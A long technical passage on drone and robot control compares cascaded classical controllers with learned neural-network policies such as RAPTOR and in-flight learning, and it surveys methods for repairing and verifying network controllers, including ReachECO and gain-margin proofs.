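Neither change can remove the offset for every payload if the policy's only inputs are the drone's present position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. When the drone is motionless at its target, these inputs are the same with and without the payload. The policy therefore commands the same thrust in both cases, although hovering with the payload requires more. To remove the offset, engineers have to give the policy a memory or another input.

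Ferede, de Croon and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end neural network based optimal quadcopter control*, corrected a persistent error by giving a neural network more inputs. They had trained the network, which had three hidden layers of 120 units, to imitate energy-saving trajectories computed by an optimisation program. It sent speed commands directly to the motors of a Parrot Bebop quadrotor. In simulation, the drone stopped at each corner of a 3 × 4 m rectangle, but in real flight it lost too much height when moving forward, gained speed and overshot the next corner.

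The researchers looked for the fault in their model of the aircraft. They calculated the turning moment on the real drone from its gyroscope readings and subtracted the moment the model predicted. The difference was a slowly varying, mostly nose-down pitch moment that the model did not include.

The researchers then gave the network three new inputs, one for the unexplained moment about each axis. They used the optimisation program to compute 100,000 new trajectories with random constant moments, and trained a new network on them. Each trajectory took about eight seconds on one processor, so a server with 256 processors would need about 52 minutes for the full set. During flight, the drone estimates the three moments and passes them to the network.

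With the new network, the drone no longer strayed far from the simulated path and overshot much less. Some overshoot remained, probably because of other effects missing from the model. The method also assumes that the unexplained moments change slowly, because the drone must filter its gyroscope readings before it can estimate them.

In a cascaded controller, the rate loop's integral term would counteract a constant pitch moment without a model or a new dataset. The network needed a larger change, but engineers can log its three new inputs in physical units. They did not have to interpret the network's weights to find or correct the fault.

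### Faults that a cascade can hide

In a cascade, a fault in one loop can also look like a fault in another. PX4's documentation warns that a badly tuned rate loop can make the aircraft twitch or fail to hold still in Position mode. The pilot may then suspect the position gain, three loops away from the cause. Rate and attitude faults are just as easy to confuse in Stabilized mode, so the documentation recommends Acro mode for testing. PX4 also has a faster logging setting for comparing targets with responses.

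Integral action can hide a hardware fault. If a damaged propeller loses 20% of its thrust, the integral terms raise that motor's command until the drone hovers normally again. The pilot may notice nothing until a hard climb pushes the motor to its limit. An engineer who logs only tracking errors would miss the damage, but it would show in the integral terms and motor commands.

A flight controller that calculates with familiar physical quantities can also contain a serious error. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter jet that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

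The faulty software was a newly designed, high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). A common autopilot design shows how such an error can affect flight. In this design, the software uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the control moment that will produce a desired motion. For rotation about one axis, the calculation is

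control moment = J·(desired angular acceleration) − (moments predicted by the model)

An error in the centre of gravity makes the predicted moment wrong. If an aircraft's moment of inertia is its mass times (2 m)², its lift equals its weight, and its centre of gravity is 10 cm from the position in the software, the resulting moment accelerates its pitch by about 14° per second squared. Without correction, the nose would move by 7° in the first second. These figures are illustrative, because General Atomics' announcement gives neither the size of the error nor the autopilot's control method.

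The company and the Air Force isolated the cause in a joint review, and the company changed the software. According to Defense One (2026), test flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash. The company's announcement does not describe how the reviewers traced the fault.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot", the mission software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing for these aircraft. The crash is therefore not evidence against learned flight control, but it does show that a controller can fail even when its quantities have a clear physical meaning. That meaning helped the reviewers trace the fault to a particular calculation, which General Atomics could then correct.

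### Retuning or retraining

A new propeller or battery changes how much thrust each motor command produces. If a new set of propellers gives 20% more thrust at every command and responds just as quickly, an engineer can divide the rate controller's overall gain K by 1.2, which would lower a gain of 0.15 to 0.125.

Falling battery voltage also changes the effective gains during a flight. According to PX4, the relation between motor command and thrust depends strongly on battery voltage. As a rough rule, thrust at a given command is proportional to the square of the voltage, so it falls by about 31% when the battery drops from 16.8 to 14 V. If the software does not compensate, the effective kr in the two-gain design falls from 20 to 13.9. The damping ratio then falls from 1 to 0.83, about the same change as a 50% increase in inertia would cause.

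A larger hardware change may also affect the timing gains. In PX4's standard form, a medium-sized frame with a 500 mm wheelbase typically has an integral setting of 1 and a derivative setting of 0.04, while a small racing drone with four-inch propellers typically has settings of 8 and 0.01. The engineer starts with low gains, tunes the proportional and derivative terms before the integral term, and lands the drone before each change. The attitude gains rarely need adjustment.

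For an ordinary learned policy, the engineer measures the new hardware, updates the simulator's parameters to match and trains again. Obtaining those parameters from measurements is called *system identification*. Ferede and colleagues, for example, fitted most of their model to sensor data from several flights. Eschmann and colleagues consider this step relatively easy and accurate for quadrotors. In their experience, delays and other details of the flight software cause more trouble when a policy moves from simulation to a real aircraft.

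Retraining need not take much computing time, since Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy in about half an hour. Testing takes more work. After a change to K, the engineer retests the rate loop and the loops outside it, with a good idea of how each should respond. But retraining may change every weight, so the engineer cannot rely on the old network's good results when judging the new one, even in conditions that the hardware change hardly affects.

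Engineers can avoid retraining for some hardware changes if they anticipate them. Ferede and colleagues attached a weight to the left side of their drone and flew the same network, which already had the three moment inputs. They compared it with a classical controller that followed precomputed trajectories, which they sped up until the drone crashed. Without the weight, the fastest classical flight beat the network's time over four laps. With the weight, the classical controller crashed at a much lower speed, and the network was faster than every successful classical flight.

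### One policy for many aircraft

RAPTOR extends this idea to nearly all the properties that distinguish one quadrotor from another. Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train a single recurrent policy by reinforcement learning on many simulated aircraft, but saw no sign that it was converging. They then divided the work into two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a separate *teacher* policy for each. The aircraft weighed between 20 g and 5 kg, and their maximum thrust was between 1.5 and 5 times their weight. Because mass grows roughly with the cube of size, the researchers sampled the cube root of the mass uniformly. This put the median mass near 1 kg instead of 2.5 kg. The inertia, motor delays and strength of random disturbances also varied.

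The second stage used *distillation*, which trains one network (the student) to imitate others (the teachers). The student receives position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and its own previous command. The teachers also receive the motor speeds and the external force, and each controls only one aircraft. To imitate them all, the student has to infer what it is flying from the aircraft's responses so far.

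After a short warm-up with flights by the teachers, the student flies the simulated aircraft itself. For each state it reaches, the matching teacher supplies the command it would have given, and training reduces the squared difference between this command and the student's. The student therefore learns from states that its own mistakes produce, which imitation of recorded expert flights does not provide.

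The student has 2,084 parameters, with 368 in the input layer, 1,648 in the recurrent layer and 68 in the output layer. Training one teacher took 31 minutes on a single processor core. Training all 1,000 took about 34 hours on a 16-core laptop, and distillation took another 1.9 hours.

Eschmann and colleagues tested RAPTOR on ten real quadrotors with four kinds of flight-control software. Nine had rigid frames like those in training, and one had a flexible frame. Each flew five laps of a figure-eight at two speeds. The root-mean-square tracking error averaged 0.11 m (range 0.07 to 0.19 m) at 10 seconds per lap and 0.20 m (range 0.17 to 0.29 m) at 5.5 seconds per lap.

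On the Crazyflie, a policy trained specifically for that aircraft had an error of 0.17 m on the faster course, compared with 0.19 m for RAPTOR. Two other learned controllers had errors of 0.23 and 0.25 m. RAPTOR was slightly less accurate than the specialised policy, but needed no system identification or retraining for each aircraft.

The researchers also replaced one, two and then three of a quadrotor's two-blade propellers with three-blade ones. RAPTOR kept the drone stable and followed trajectories in each case, although all four propellers had been identical on every simulated aircraft. When the researchers rested a tool on top of a flying drone, RAPTOR adapted to the added weight and the drone did not stay below its target height. A larger quadrotor hovered with 1.2 kg of water bottles attached and followed trajectories with 600 g.

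RAPTOR became less accurate outside the range of aircraft used in training. In a different simulator, it flew a quadrotor with a maximum thrust of about 12 times its weight, more than twice the training limit. The quadrotor remained stable but had a substantial height error. When the researchers limited the thrust to five times the weight, tracking became excellent. RAPTOR also overshot on fast courses, which the researchers attribute mainly to its having no information about the path ahead.

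RAPTOR infers the aircraft's properties from its inputs, which include velocity relative to the target velocity. If the target velocity jumps, the inputs look as if the aircraft had accelerated impossibly fast, and the policy could wrongly infer a much more powerful drone or stronger gravity. To reduce this problem, Eschmann and colleagues trained RAPTOR with smoothly moving targets as well as fixed ones, but sudden jumps were absent or extremely rare in that training.

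A lost connection could cause such a jump. Eschmann and colleagues say in the PX4 manual that sending targets by radio is unreliable. If no target arrives for 200 ms, the software substitutes the drone's current position and a velocity of zero. For a drone following a target at 10 m/s, the target velocity would then drop to zero in a single step. An engineer investigating a sudden lurch should check the log for missing targets before suspecting the network.

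RAPTOR makes hardware changes easier to handle but can make deliberate changes of behaviour slower. To make flight calmer, an engineer using a cascade may only need to change one or two gains. With RAPTOR's original method, the engineer changes the reward, trains 1,000 new teachers and repeats the distillation, which takes about 36 hours on the same laptop. Methods that alter a trained network directly might avoid this, but they may have side effects.

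Each new aircraft still needs a flight test. The manual recommends assigning RAPTOR to a spring-loaded switch. The pilot takes off with the classical controller, activates RAPTOR for a fraction of a second, releases the switch, and then gradually extends the test.

### Policies that keep learning in flight

RAPTOR's weights stay fixed after training. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a policy whose weights change while the drone flies. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and sends thrust and rotation-rate targets to a conventional rate controller on the aircraft.

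Learning repeats a cycle:

1. The drone flies with the current policy, and a workstation records its motion.
2. A second network learns to correct the errors of a simple physical model. This takes about three seconds.
3. The program simulates many short flights with the corrected model, starting from states that the real drone has just visited, and uses them to improve the policy. This takes about six seconds.
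4. The program adjusts how fast the drone should fly the route.

The fourth step uses a number α that stretches or compresses the timetable, with smaller values meaning faster flight. The program changes α to reduce

λ_speed·α + λ_safe·Σ Ψ(E − E_limit)

where E is the predicted tracking error at each moment and the two λ coefficients set the importance of speed and safety. The function Ψ is close to zero when the error is well below its limit and rises steadily above it. The drone therefore speeds up while the model predicts accurate tracking and slows down when the predicted error is too large.

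On a straight course flown back and forth, the top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. On a figure-eight, it rose from 2.2 to 7.2 m/s. In an inspection task with a fan blowing across the route, the time fell from 12 to 7 seconds after ten updates.

The researchers then changed the hardware by adding 60 g to the 192 g drone, clipping the propeller tips, and finally doing both. The tracking error was large immediately after each change but fell sharply after a single update. The policy then learned a new top speed, lower than that of the undamaged drone. The adaptation took about nine seconds of computing and made a new round of system identification and training unnecessary.

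These flights took place under favourable conditions. A motion-capture system measured the drone's state 100 times a second, and the learning ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics processor. The correction network learns only from states the drone visits during stable flight, so the model may be inaccurate near the limits of control.

Learning in flight complicates *version control*, the practice of recording which software was running when. Ren and colleagues number their policies from 0 to 12. At nine seconds per update, an aircraft that kept learning could produce 400 versions in an hour. Storing those versions would be manageable. The weights between the two hidden layers take up about 0.26 MB per version, or roughly 105 MB for all 400, and the other layers would add somewhat more.

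*Regression testing* is harder. Engineers repeat tests that an earlier version passed to check that a change has not broken anything. A ten-minute set of test flights takes as long as 66 updates, so the version under test would be out of date before the tests ended. Ren and colleagues measured each version's lap time and tracking error on the route it was learning. A user would also have to check that version 12 still hovered and landed properly, because training on one set of states can change commands in others.

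Engineers could stop the learning before an aircraft enters service and test the final policy like any other. If the learning must continue, they could require each new version to pass a set of simulated flights before it takes control. They would also need to test the learning program, for example by starting it with different payloads and damaged propellers and checking that none of the resulting versions exceeds the set limits.

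Going back to an earlier version may also be unsafe, because a version that flew well with intact propellers can have large errors after the tips break off. The record for each version therefore has to include the policy's weights, the correction network, the value of α, the flight data used for training and the condition of the aircraft.

RAPTOR is easier to manage because one set of weights serves every aircraft. PX4 loads these weights from a file on the memory card, so users can replace the policy without reinstalling the flight software. An engineer then has to record the weight and software versions separately. RAPTOR's hidden state also changes during flight, so two drones with identical weights can respond differently to the same measurements. To reproduce a response, a test has to replay every input since the policy was activated. The integral terms in a cascade also depend on the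 past, but an engineer can log them in physical units and set them directly at the start of a test.

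## Can a network controller be repaired without side effects?

If a trained controller works well except in a few known situations, an engineer would usually *fine-tune* it. This means collecting the failures, writing down the command the network should have given in each, and continuing training on those examples. But a training step that corrects one command also changes others. In severe cases, called *catastrophic forgetting*, the network loses an old skill while it learns a new one.

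Fine-tuning may not even remove the original failures. Training lowers an average error, which can be low even when a few commands still break a limit. The engineer can keep testing the network and retraining it on the remaining failures, but this process is not guaranteed to end. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, warn that it can cycle, with each round of training meeting one safety requirement and breaking another.

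*Repair* methods start from an explicit statement of what must change, and most also specify what must stay the same.

### Repair as an optimisation problem

Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, start with a trained network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs for those inputs, such as a speed limit. A solver then looks for new weights that

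minimise (squared error on the original training data) + δ

subject to two conditions: the requirement holds for every supplied input, and no weight changes by more than δ.

The requirement is a hard constraint, so the solver cannot accept a small violation in return for a lower error elsewhere.

The two-unit height controller shows why the error term matters. Its command is 2·ReLU(e + 1) − 1.5·ReLU(e − 1) − 2, and the engineer wants the drone to climb at no more than 2 m/s, instead of 2.5 m/s, when it is two metres too low. If the solver may change the two weights and the final offset by Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, the requirement is

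3Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ ≤ −0.5

The solution with the smallest δ lowers all three numbers by 0.1, but the drone then sinks at 0.2 m/s when it is on target. If the solver instead keeps the commands at errors of −1, 0 and 1 metre as close as possible to the old ones, it changes only the second weight. That change preserves those three commands, but it also slows the climb from farther away, where the engineer supplied no example.

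In a larger network, a change of weights can also switch hidden units on or off. The solver therefore needs a variable φ, equal to 0 or 1, for each affected unit and each example. If z is the weighted sum that enters a unit, x is the unit's output, and z always lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, four inequalities reproduce the ReLU:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ z − l·(1 − φ), x ≤ u·φ

When φ = 1, the constraints force x to equal z, and when φ = 0, they force x to be zero. The result is a *mixed-integer quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Majd and colleagues repair only one layer at a time, because repairing several together would mean multiplying unknown weights by each other. The output layer is the easiest to repair, since it has no ReLU, but sometimes no change to that layer alone can meet the requirement.

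One test of the method used a simulated wheeled robot whose controller had two hidden layers of ten units. The original network steered towards a goal without accounting for an obstacle. After the solver repaired the last layer using 100 example trajectories, the robot slowed near the obstacle and avoided it. The repair changed weights by up to 2.45, whereas correcting two groups of wrong advisories in a much larger aircraft collision-avoidance network took changes of about 0.001 or less.

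### A test on a prosthetic ankle

In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), Majd, Clark and colleagues tested a later version on a powered ankle prosthesis. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units receives recent angles and rotation rates of the upper and lower leg and outputs an ankle angle, which a conventional controller tracks. The researchers trained the network to imitate recordings of a person walking, repaired it with 150 examples and tested it on 2,000 others.

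They imposed three requirements, one at a time: a range for the ankle angle, a limit on how fast it may change, and a ban on certain combinations of thigh and ankle angles. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of faulty cases that the method corrected, and the second is the share of test cases that went from safe to faulty. Both are averages over 50 runs.

| Requirement | Repair | Fine-tuning | Retraining from scratch |
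|---|---|---|---|
| Angle range | 99% / 0.09% | 97% / 0.95% | 98% / 0.65% |
| Rate of change | 98% / 0.19% | 88% / 2.47% | 98% / 0.28% |
| Banned combinations | 93% / 0.11% | 72% / 0.27% | 76% / 0.12% |

Repair did not correct every faulty case because its guarantee covers only the examples given to the solver. Retraining did almost as well on the two simpler requirements, although the researchers had to supply correct target angles by hand. Repair had a clear advantage only on the banned combinations. Repair took two to eight minutes on average, compared with less than half a minute for fine-tuning.

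The researchers also tested REASSURE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network around each fault. Its guarantee is broader because it covers the whole linear region that contains a faulty input. Yet on the rate requirement it corrected only 19% of the faults and turned 85% of the test cases from safe to faulty.

In ten-minute walking tests, an able-bodied volunteer wore the prosthesis on an adapter. The repaired networks kept the ankle angle and its rate of change within the limits, even though the device's extra weight produced strides unlike those in the training data.

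Larger networks take much longer to repair. Repairing the last hidden layer of the 32-unit network with 150 examples requires 4,800 on-off variables. Repairing a 256-unit layer with 1,000 examples requires 256,000, and the quadrotor network that Kunapuli and colleagues trained has layers of that width. When Majd and colleagues stopped the solver after ten hours on a network of the same width, the best solution it had found corrected all the faulty cases. In a 64-unit layer, repairing only ten well-chosen units cut the time from six hours to 30 minutes with nearly the same result, but some random choices of ten units made the repair impossible.

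To cover every input in a region, an engineer can alternate the solver with a verifier, a program that searches for remaining violations and returns them to the solver as new examples. If this loop ends, the requirement holds throughout the region, but Majd and colleagues do not prove that the loop ends.

### Protecting behaviour that already works

An engineer can also limit side effects by choosing a network whose numbers have more local roles. Santa Cruz and colleagues used a *two-level lattice* network, which computes a list of linear functions, takes the smallest value in each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima:

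u = max over groups j of [min over functions i in group j of (wᵢ·x + bᵢ)]

In any region, the command equals one of the linear functions, and each function has its own weights. The engineer can therefore find the function that produced a failure and first change only that one. A second calculation then adjusts the other functions so that the minimum and maximum still select the repaired one at the point of failure. Both calculations are convex, meaning that any local optimum is also global, so solvers handle them quickly.

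The researchers repaired a simulated car's steering controller, which had 50 linear functions in ten groups. The failure started 1 mm from a forbidden area, and the two calculations took 1.9 and 6.5 seconds. According to the published coefficients, the repair changed the command at that point from a 0.5 rad/s turn towards the area to a 9.9 rad/s turn away from it, an extreme correction.

The method also preserves an earlier proof of safety for a separate set of starting states, but in this example only for seven steps of 0.01 s. This is a weak test of whether the repair preserves safe behaviour, because the car travels only about 2 cm in that time and those starting states were more than 3 m from the forbidden area.

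Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, make preserving successful behaviour the main condition of a repair. They divide the starting states into small regions and use a verifier to find those from which the controller always succeeds, which are then protected. Their program makes small random changes to all the weights. It favours changes that improve results from the failing regions, sometimes accepts a slightly worse result to avoid getting stuck, and rejects any change that causes a failure from a sampled state in a protected region. The verifier checks every region again at the end.

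The program was tested on an underwater vehicle that must stay within a set distance of a pipe for 30 seconds, and on a simulated car that must drive out of a valley.

| | Underwater vehicle | Car in a valley |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Two of 32 units | Two of 16 units |
| Regions with failures before repair | 896 of 2,000 | 523 of 900 |
| Repaired with protection | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
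| Repaired without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Verified regions lost with protection | 0 of 141 | 0 of 366 |
| Verified regions lost without protection | 9 of 141 | 29 of 366 |

Protection prevented no repairs on the vehicle but prevented 66 on the car. Lu and colleagues counted a region as repaired when all 100 sampled starts succeeded, which is weaker than a proof. The number of verified regions rose only from 141 to 173 for the vehicle and from 366 to 469 for the car.

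The car's figures also imply a side effect. Repairing 123 of the 523 failing regions should have left 400, but 410 regions had failures afterwards, so ten regions that had shown no failures must have started to fail. The verifier had never proved those regions safe, so the program did not protect them.

Verification also takes time, averaging 233 seconds per region for the vehicle. On 40 processors, one pass over all 2,000 regions would take a little over three hours for the vehicle and about twelve hours for the car.

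### Why the wrong command may come before the failure

When a classifier mislabels an image, the faulty output is itself the failure. A controller's failure depends on a sequence of commands. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes the closed loop with the equation

x_next = f(x, π(x))

where x is the state, π the policy and f the plant's response. The controller is safe if no sequence of states that begins in an allowed starting state ever enters the unsafe set.

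A car is 10 m behind another and closing at 40 m/s. Its controller acts every 0.1 s, and full braking reduces the closing speed by 100 m/s each second, an unrealistically strong value from a research benchmark. If the car brakes now, it needs 40²/(2·100) = 8 m and avoids a collision with 2 m to spare. If it coasts for one step, the gap shrinks to 6 m and full braking can no longer prevent a collision. If it coasts for another step, the gap shrinks to 2 m and the cars collide 0.05 s later. Changing only the last command before impact would therefore not prevent the collision.

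The *losing set* is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. Here it contains every state in which the gap is no larger than the stopping distance. An engineer who knows the losing set can repair the controller one step at a time by forbidding any command that leads into it. For most plants, no formula for the losing set is available, and for sufficiently general systems, no algorithm can compute it exactly.

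The wheeled-robot repair needed similar advance knowledge. Majd and colleagues supplied a *barrier function*, a formula that limits how quickly the robot may approach the obstacle. Obeying this limit at each moment is enough to keep the robot safe. Lu and colleagues did not need a barrier function because their program scores whole trajectories, but it searches for better weights at random and does not identify which command to change.

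### ReachECO step by step

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReachECO, a program that works backwards from a possible failure to a point where a different command would still help. ReachECO requires a controller that divides the state space into rectangular cells and assigns one command to each.

The researchers used Differentiable Weightless Controllers (DWCs), which Kresse and Lampert designed for fast hardware with very low energy use (*Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, 2025). A DWC turns each measurement into a list of ones and zeros by comparing it with a series of thresholds. Layers of small lookup tables then process these bits. Each table has six inputs and stores an output for each of the 64 possible combinations. The number of ones in the final layer determines the command. States whose measurements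 fall between the same thresholds produce the same bits and therefore the same command.

Engineers can train a DWC with gradient descent, much as they would an ordinary network. Kresse and Lampert report that DWCs performed competitively with standard networks on five simulated robot tasks, including one with a humanoid. Each table in a DWC has few connections, so an engineer can trace which measurements influence a command.

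ReachECO repairs such a controller in six steps:

1. Starting from boxes that contain every allowed starting state, the program computes boxes that contain every state the closed loop can reach by the next controller step. This is a form of *reachability analysis*. The program splits the boxes along cell boundaries, so that the controller gives one command throughout each box.
2. The program marks a box as failing if the plant could enter the unsafe set before the next step, or could arrive in a state already known to be losing.
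3. For each failing box, the program tries other commands. A command works only if every box it can lead to also has a working command, and so on for the required number of steps. That number starts at one.
4. If no command works, the program goes back to the preceding box and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. When every available command leads to a losing state, it can add the box to the losing set, which shortens later searches.
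5. Once every failure has a safe continuation, a solver chooses one command for each affected cell and tries to stay close to the original controller.
6. The program repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect, because the repaired controller sends the plant to different states.

In the braking example, the program would find no working command at a gap of 2 m or 6 m and choose full braking at 10 m.

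Conflicts can arise in the fifth step because each cell can have only one command, and one failure might require braking in a cell where another requires acceleration. The program therefore stores all the safe continuations it finds for each failure, so the solver has alternatives. If none are compatible, the program moves back another step and looks for an earlier intervention, possibly in a different cell. If the conflict remains at the starting states, the program returns "unknown".

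Kresse and colleagues proved that ReachECO always finishes, under assumptions that include a finite set of cells and commands. Any controller it returns is safe in the model for the chosen number of steps, or indefinitely if the set of reachable states stops growing. An "unknown" result does not prove that repair is impossible, because the boxes may have been too coarse or ReachECO may have tried too few commands.

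The finished repair is a small circuit that adds a correction to the original command:

π_new(x) = π_old(x) + Σ g_q(x)·Δ_q

Here g_q(x) is 1 when the state is in repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the stored correction for that cell. The circuit identifies the cell from threshold comparisons that the controller already makes. Outside the repaired cells, it adds zero, so the command is unchanged. The patch runs alongside the controller and adds no delay. The "ECO" in ReachECO stands for *engineering change order*, which chip designers use to make a small correction to an existing circuit.

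### Results on three benchmarks

Kresse and colleagues first repaired five DWCs for adaptive cruise control, the task in the braking example. Before repair, the controllers collided in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs. Afterwards none collided, and ReachECO proved all five safe for unlimited time. The proofs covered about 96% of the states, within the chosen range of distances, from which a car approaching the one ahead could still avoid a collision. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, but much of the increase came from avoiding the large penalty for collisions.

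The next table compares the methods for starting distances of up to 100 m. The last column gives the share of states in which the command changed.

| Method | Safety information supplied | Proved safe | Time | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Losing set | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning a DWC | Losing set | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning a ReLU network | Losing set | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
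| REASSURE patch on a ReLU network | Losing set | Not checked | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | Unsafe set | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning on a ReLU network | Unsafe set | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

Fine-tuning changed almost every command of the DWC, even though half of each training batch consisted of safe examples with their original commands. The REASSURE patch changed the fewest commands, partly because the network it repaired was safer to begin with. The verifier did not support the patched network's structure, so it could not prove the network safe.

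ReachECO's run time depends heavily on how far ahead it must search. For starting distances of up to 30 m, it took 163 seconds without learning any losing states, 29 seconds when it learned them along the way, and 3 seconds with the exact losing set. At 100 m, some failures required looking at least eleven steps ahead. With eleven possible commands at each step, there were up to 11¹¹ (about 285 billion) sequences to search, which made the full search infeasible. Restricting the search to full braking solved the problem, but an engineer had to know that braking was the right response.

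In the Docking2D benchmark, a spacecraft must stay within a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m from the docking point to 0.2 m/s on arrival. ReachECO had to analyze more than 850 steps, and it certified all three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third, which had been safe in only 76% of simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309 of roughly 690 million cells.

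That is less than 0.001% of the cells, but the patch's circuit required about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the controller's 6,900.

For Car2D, a simulated car steering around two obstacles, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 of its 40,000 cells. The simulated runs almost never entered some of the changed cells. Those cells may contain rare failures that the runs missed, or the boxes used in the analysis may have included states that the car could never reach, in which case some of the corrections were unnecessary.

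These systems have only two to four state variables. The PX4 network has 15 inputs, so a cell-based version would have 10¹⁵ cells with just ten intervals per input. The patch would store only the repaired cells, but ReachECO would have to follow boxes through every cell the drone could reach. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to such systems the most important remaining challenge. They also had to derive separate bounds on the plant's motion for each benchmark.

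### What exact locality depends on

ReachECO can confine a correction to one cell because a DWC's command may jump at a cell boundary. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so a correction to it must also be continuous and fade to zero around the chosen point. In the height-controller example, the three extra units spread a correction at two metres over the range from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, and a narrower correction would need a steeper slope.

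Cells also limit how precisely the controller can be corrected, because a correction applies to a whole cell even if only one corner of it is dangerous. In the cruise controller, each cell spans about 2.5 m of distance and 5 m/s of closing speed. Smaller cells would allow finer corrections but would take more work to verify.

The locality applies to commands, not to the resulting motion, because a car that brakes harder in a repaired cell reaches different states afterwards.

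The patch also leaves the trained lookup tables unchanged, so it makes the learned controller safer without making those tables easier to understand. Kresse and colleagues compare the patch to a *shield*, a safety program that overrides dangerous commands during operation, except that ReachECO works out the overrides beforehand. An engineer could attach a similar table of exceptions to a classical controller.

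### A patch compared with a gain

Raising the rate gain kr from 20 to 25 in the two-gain quadrotor cascade changes the torque whenever the rotation rate is off target, but the engineer can calculate that the natural frequency will rise from 10 to 11.2 rad/s and the damping ratio from 1 to 1.12. A patch to a network controller affects only the cells on its list, but no comparable formula describes how the motion will change.

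An engineer can read each entry in a patch more easily than a network weight, because the entry gives a cell's boundaries in physical units and the change to the command. But a list of 3,309 corrections is not a design rule that the engineer could adapt to another spacecraft.

If a drone overshoots after every fast stop, changing a gain is better than applying a patch, because the fault affects the whole response. To use ReachECO, the engineer would have to define an unsafe set, such as all positions more than 20 cm past the target. The program would then correct individual cells until the drone stayed within that limit, but the motion might not become smoother. A patch is more useful when a vehicle is unsafe only at certain combinations of distance and speed, since lowering a gain would also slow its response elsewhere.

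The gain is also easier to adapt to hardware changes, because an engineer can rescale it for a heavier payload. ReachECO's corrections depend on the old model of the plant, so the engineer would have to update the model and rerun the analysis.

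## What can be proved, and what must be proved again after a change?

Test flights show how a controller behaves only in the situations tested, whereas a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions. For a classical loop, the proof can be short enough to repeat by hand each time engineers retune the loop.

### A stability proof for a rate loop

Suppose that a rate loop with an effective gain of k responds to each measurement τ seconds late, because sensing, computing and the motors all take time. The error e in the rotation rate then obeys

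e′(t) = −k·e(t − τ)

The solutions are combinations of terms that vary as exp(s·t), where each s satisfies

s + k·exp(−s·τ) = 0

A term dies out if the real part of its s is negative. For very small k, every term dies out. As k rises, the values of s move continuously, so the loop can become unstable only when some s passes through a purely imaginary value iν, which means a steady oscillation at ν radians per second. Substituting iν and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

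k·cos(ντ) = 0 and ν = k·sin(ντ)

As k rises from zero, these equations first hold when ντ = π/2 and ν = k. The loop is therefore stable as long as k·τ is less than π/2.

With k = 20 per second and τ = 20 ms, k·τ is 0.4. The gain can rise to 78.5 per second, 3.9 times its current value, before the loop becomes unstable. This ratio is the *gain margin*. If the engineer raises k to 30, k·τ becomes 0.6 and the margin falls to 2.6. If a payload instead increases the inertia by half, the effective k falls from 20 to 13.3 and the margin rises to 5.9. Each new check takes one line, although the engineer must also check the loops outside this one.

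The proof holds only for a linear model with a fixed delay. If the torque instead approaches its commanded value gradually, with a time constant of 20 ms, the same loop is stable at every gain, though it shakes more as the gain rises. Real motors and software combine some fixed delay with some gradual response, so engineers usually keep a gain margin of two or more.

The proof also assumes that the motors never saturate. For example, an unstable plant x′ = 2x + u with the controller u = −5x gives x′ = −3x without saturation, so every deviation dies out. But if u cannot exceed 1 in either direction, a deviation of 0.6 grows without limit, because 2x is already 1.2 and the controller can cancel only 1 of it. The linear proof therefore holds only for small deviations.

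### Bounding a network's commands

Because a network has no single k to put into such a formula, a verifier can instead calculate limits on the network's commands over a whole range of inputs. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes the range through the network one operation at a time.

The two-unit height controller shows how it works:

π(e) = 2·ReLU(e + 1) − 1.5·ReLU(e − 1) − 2

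Suppose the drone is between one and three metres too low, so that e runs from 1 to 3. The first ReLU then lies between 2 and 4, and the second between 0 and 2. Combining the extremes of these ranges gives an interval bound on the command from 2·2 − 1.5·2 − 2 = −1 m/s to 2·4 − 1.5·0 − 2 = 6 m/s, although the true range is only 2 to 3 m/s. From the interval bound alone, an engineer could not rule out that the controller would command a drone below its target to descend.

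The bound is loose because its lower end uses e = 1 in the first unit and e = 3 in the second, but the drone cannot be in both places at once. A verifier can avoid this by carrying formulas in e through the network instead of plain ranges. Both units stay on for every e from 1 to 3, so their terms combine into 0.5·e + 1.5, which gives exactly 2 to 3 m/s.

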